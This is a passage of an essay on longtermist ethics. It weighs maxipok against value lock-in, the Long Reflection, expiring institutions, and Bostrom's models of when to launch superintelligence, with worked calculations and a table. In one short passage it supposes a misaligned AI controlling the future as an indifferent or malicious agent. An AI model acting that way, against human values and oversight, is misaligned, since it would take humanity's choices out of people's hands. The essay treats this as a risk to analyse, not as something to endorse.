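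The second argument is about uncertainty. Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to the view that every future is worth either 0 or 100, and 50% to the view that any value between them is equally likely. They should then think there is a 40% chance that the future is worth between 10 and 90. MacAskill and Assadi admit that this reasoning is too simple, because the best futures might be worth far more if Dichotomy is true, and that possibility would then dominate the calculation. They answer that nobody knows how to compare value across moral theories like this, and that if we did, ever more extreme and less likely theories would dominate.

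Defenders of maxipok could still say that only catastrophes have lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Their reply depends on the case for lock-in, including the uncertain step in which an AGI checks its successors for value drift.

### Replies on behalf of maxipok

In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a collection of Effective Altruism Forum posts, Cotton-Barratt argues that maxipok is a heuristic, so it makes little sense to call it false. He says people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules they might realistically follow. MacAskill and Assadi test a much stricter claim, that in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action close to the best overall is also nearly as close to the best at reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt doubts that Bostrom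 would have accepted this claim, and wants practical guidance for finding better actions as well as proof that they exist. MacAskill and Assadi suggest some actions, such as spreading power more widely among the institutions that will govern AGI, but they don't show that people would do better by following these suggestions than by following maxipok.

Cotton-Barratt also defends a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that would move humanity away from the best futures would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. These lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so people following maxipok would already try to prevent them. This is probably the most important reply, because it implies that the world government, with its permanent loss of only 5%, is an unusual case. But neither side has much evidence about how large the losses from lock-in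 would typically be.

Another forum reader argued that rivals such as the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to decide. Even if they agreed on survival, they would still have to work out how to achieve it. One reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, objected that nobody knows whether slowing AI development or continuing it would reduce the risk more.

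Values may become locked in without anyone facing a single decision that they can recognize as irreversible. Bezos's advice about one-way doors assumes that somebody can recognize such a decision before making it. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States might turn out to have shaped the very long-term future, if their country wins a race to superintelligence and AGIs then enforce institutions based on the founders' liberal ideas. In that case, the founders, later voters, AI developers and the negotiators of a new world order would each have made part of the choice. Finnveden and colleagues likewise think that values could become more stable over hundreds of years, with no sharp point at which lock-in happens. Each person involved could correctly conclude that their own decision was reversible.

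## What keeping options open requires and costs

Bostrom also argues that people may be badly confused about what is good and may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. If so, they have good reason to protect, and if possible improve, humanity's ability to work out what is valuable and act on it. An existential catastrophe would end that ability, so people who disagree about which future is best can still agree to avoid such a catastrophe. Unlike the earlier arguments, this argument from ignorance does not depend on how large the future might be or on which values would be bad to make permanent.

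Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might pick a future that looked ideal but was terribly flawed. The sensible response is to put off the wish until people know more.

People need more than survival to be in a good position to choose. Bostrom wants humanity to reach a state with much better knowledge and judgement, more ability to coordinate, and more technology and resources, without corrupting its values on the way. He doubts that the fastest route there is the best one. A civilisation that discovers an easy way to cause mass destruction before it learns to coordinate may not last. Atomic bombs might have been easy to build, but they need material that is rare and expensive to make.

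Ord turns the argument into three steps. Humanity should first reach existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. It should then undertake the Long Reflection, and only after that try to achieve its potential. Security doesn't require zero risk. In Ord's example, if the risk is 1% this century and falls by a tenth every century, humanity has about a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If the risk stays at 1%, humanity lasts only about 100 more centuries on average.

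Writers differ widely on how long the reflection should take. Ord suggests centuries or more, Greaves and colleagues suggest perhaps tens of thousands of years, and in 2018 MacAskill suggested perhaps a million.

### Would anyone stop a bad future?

If humanity survives, its descendants can decide later whether the future is worth continuing, whereas extinction settles the matter now. This seems to give even a pessimist a reason to prevent extinction, but Rozendal (2019) points out in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future* that the option has value only if those descendants are both able and motivated to change course. People like that would probably have made the future good already. The worrying futures are those in which people are powerful but unwise, or cannot coordinate.

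Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, make the same objection about settling space. To call it off for moral reasons, future decision-makers would need good values and an accurate idea of what settlement would be like. They would also have to resist strong economic incentives and stop every group that wanted to go ahead. Most of the expected harm comes from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents, such as a misaligned AI, who would make worse decisions than people today. Lukas Gloor, who writes about preventing suffering in the far future, adds that leaving moral philosophy to later generations relies on them to act on it, which they would do in the futures that need it least.

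The small example from the first section shows how much this matters. There, acting at once was worth 2, and waiting was worth 5 because the chooser would drop the plan if the news was bad. Suppose instead that the later chooser heeds bad news only with probability q, and otherwise goes ahead and loses 10. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 − 1 = 1 + 4q.

Waiting is worth more than 2 only if q is above 0.25. Its value depends on how the later chooser behaves when the news is bad, not on how wise choosers are on average. Suppose the later chooser would be wise in 90% of the good cases but only 10% of the bad ones. The chooser would be wise 58% of the time overall, but q would be just 0.1, so waiting would be worth 1.4 and acting now would be better.

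Brauner and Grosse-Holz tried to estimate the value of having the option not to settle space. In their model, the value of the future had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option added 0.07. The inputs were guesses, but the result helps explain why they call the option's value "fairly moderate".

The best reply is that this counts only the value of being able to stop. Brauner and Grosse-Holz explicitly exclude the more general value of keeping options open, which is the subject of Bostrom's argument. Even if wise descendants never needed to stop a bad future, they could still make a good one much better. If they had a 60% chance of being in charge, and reflection let them raise the value of the future from 10 to 15, it would add 3 in expectation, compared with only 0.4 from the power to stop when q is 0.1.

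There are also reasons to prevent extinction that don't involve option value. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think future agents are more likely to be indifferent to what we value than to want the exact opposite, so the future is probably better than a pessimist would expect. Indifference can still do great harm, though. Factory farming exists because people want meat, not because they want animals to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, along with Rozendal, also point out that efforts to prevent extinction often prevent smaller catastrophes that humanity would survive but that might leave it with worse institutions.

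The objection therefore doesn't refute Bostrom, who said that future people would need both power and a tendency to use it wisely. But it changes what his argument supports, because if survival is valuable for what people will later decide, its value depends heavily on who will be deciding and whether they will listen to bad news. For someone whose main concern is preventing extreme suffering, survival offers little unless those people are wise and will listen.

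### The lock-in paradox

A long reflection would fail if one group could make its values permanent while everyone else was still thinking. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill therefore wants to protect free speech, encourage political experiments and perhaps stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one firm from dominating a market. Without these measures, he thinks, the ideologies that produced the most military power would win, whether or not they were right. But the measures would have to last as long as the reflection. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because people would first have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

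Hanson (2021) had already rejected the long reflection entirely in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he warned that a power able to enforce reflection could make values permanent, and guessed that values would converge faster under such a power than under open competition. He doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past, so he expects less benefit from the reflection than MacAskill does.

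A commenter in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the long reflection* replies that the real disagreement is about values, because Hanson isn't trying to make the future good by present standards. That may explain why he sees so little to gain from reflection, but it doesn't answer his warning about central power. That warning should worry supporters of reflection most of all, because a permanent ruler would end their project.

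MacAskill's more recent answer, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), is to make major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it longer is "an act of force and not of right". MacAskill's successful example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

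MacAskill thinks expiry dates would be especially useful where nobody yet knows the right answer, such as what rights to give AIs and who may use the resources of space. This makes the paradox less severe, because the only rule that has to last is that the other rules lapse. Somebody still has to enforce that rule, though. Intelsat's founders had no way to make an AGI enforce their interim terms forever, but a government that could do this could also ignore the expiry date.

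Letting a rule expire can also leave people with fewer options. Suppose countries ban claims on other star systems for 20 years and then fail to agree on a renewal. The ban ends, and the first successful claim may be permanent. A rule that protects later choices therefore needs a different default from one that restricts them. MacAskill's other suggestions suit this purpose better. For example, he proposes that new space laws allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, so that a failure to agree leaves other star systems unclaimed.

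### Could reflection continue after AGI?

When *The Precipice* came out, some readers asked Ord how a reflection lasting centuries could fit with AGI. If AGI arrives this century and someone has to decide what it should value, the most important choice comes before the reflection has properly started. And if the AGI is aligned with human values, it could speed up the thinking so much that the reflection need not be long.

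*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the sceptical view, based on the second point, that people should work only on aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and leave the other problems to it. Speed is a real advantage, since an AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person could do a century's worth of thinking in about five weeks. MacAskill allows for this in his proposal for expiring laws, which could lapse after a set amount of computation rather than a set number of years.

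People would still need time to follow the AI's arguments and decide whether to accept them, unless they took its word. They would also need the power to act on what they learned. Forethought points out that whoever builds the superintelligence has to choose its chain of command, and that the builders might end up as something like a world government. If they make it loyal to a single ruler, it could be very good at moral philosophy and still take orders from someone who doesn't care about it.

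A long reflection could therefore coexist with AGI, but only if the people in charge of the first systems deliberately leave the large questions open. Several of the choices that decide this, such as who controls the systems and whether anyone can remove those people, have to be made before the reflection begins, so Ord's three steps may not be separable in practice. The strict policing that security might require could also suppress the free discussion that reflection needs.

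### What waiting costs the future

For someone who cares mainly about the size of the future, delay costs very little. The universe is expanding, so entire galaxies move beyond humanity's reach every year, but Ord puts the loss at only about one part in five billion of humanity's potential per year. A wait that made the future 1% better would be worthwhile even if it took

0.01 × 5,000,000,000 = 50 million years.

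Bostrom had similarly argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that very long delays in technology could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk, and ten years later he called a delay of several million years "brief".

These figures assume that humanity faces no existential risk while it waits. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity loses 1% of its expected future in about 10,000 years, not 50 million. At Ord's estimate of one in six for the next hundred years, spread evenly, it loses 1% in about five and a half years. (Much of that risk comes from AI, so a pause in AI development would reduce it.) Ord puts security before reflection because, when the risk is high, even a short delay loses a significant share of the expected future. The case for patience in *Astronomical Waste* holds only once the risk is low.

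### What waiting costs the living

People alive today can't wait 50 million years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers when to build superintelligence from their point of view, leaving out future generations. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

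His first model has only two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they would have the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds permanently, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

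In the second model, people can wait while researchers make the technology safer. The best waiting time depends on the risk of launching today and the share of the remaining risk that researchers remove each year. The table gives some examples from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Risk removed per year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
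| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In this model, each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any year of waiting. If the launch risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the first year of waiting cuts it by 10 percentage points and the second by 5, so both are worth the wait. The third cuts it by only 2.5 points, about the same as the chance of dying that year, and the best time to launch is partway through that year. When the risk falls very slowly, waiting usually reduces it too little to be worthwhile, and when it falls very fast, a short wait is enough. The best wait is longest when the starting risk is high and falls at a moderate rate.

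Bostrom's 2.5% figure is too high for short delays because he assumes that people are equally likely to die at any age. The world's 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.8% of its population a year. Using 0.8% in his formula raises the best wait in the example from 2.6 years to about 4.3. Both waits are short compared with centuries of reflection, but the difference is large for anyone deciding whether to pause.

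Bostrom adds that people should usually wait longer if they care less about years in the distant future, and wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. He also expects researchers to make faster progress on safety once they have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. Safety tests during the pause would help only if the people in charge let the results change their plans, the same condition that decided whether waiting was worthwhile in the example with q.

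A pause meant to keep options open could also become permanent, and humanity could lose its most important option, reaching technological maturity. Bostrom suggests that when the launch date arrives, people may always prefer to put it off a little longer. Under his earlier classification, a ban that kept humanity from ever reaching technological maturity would be permanent stagnation, which is an existential catastrophe.

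In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the starting point of Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, which leaves out future generations even though many living people care about them. He doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like a 95% risk of death for a chance at a thousand years of life. He also thinks nobody should take such a step without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and says Bostrom never mentions consent. A critic commenting on the paper on the forum LessWrong predicted that people would quote it as a general case for speeding up. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold this view all things considered, and was working out one part of a more complex moral view.

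That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but it limits what we can conclude from the numbers. Once future generations count, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh years of delay, as it did in *Astronomical Waste*. The paper does establish that waiting places a real burden on particular people, above all the old and the sick. Supporters of a long reflection have to justify asking them to bear it.

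Bezos's advice to take one-way doors slowly assumes that waiting is safe. Here, some people will die during the wait, and the wait itself can be dangerous. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI lab that learns during a pause but still faces some risk, so another month is worthwhile only if it removes more risk from later development than it adds. Rivals may also act first. MacAskill hopes that the United States and China could agree to slow down, since neither government wants a sudden upheaval and each could probably detect cheating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rival states and finds that pausing is a state's best choice once the risk of catastrophe is high enough. But a government that believes the risk is low may keep going, and if it is wrong, the countries that waited will suffer the catastrophe too.
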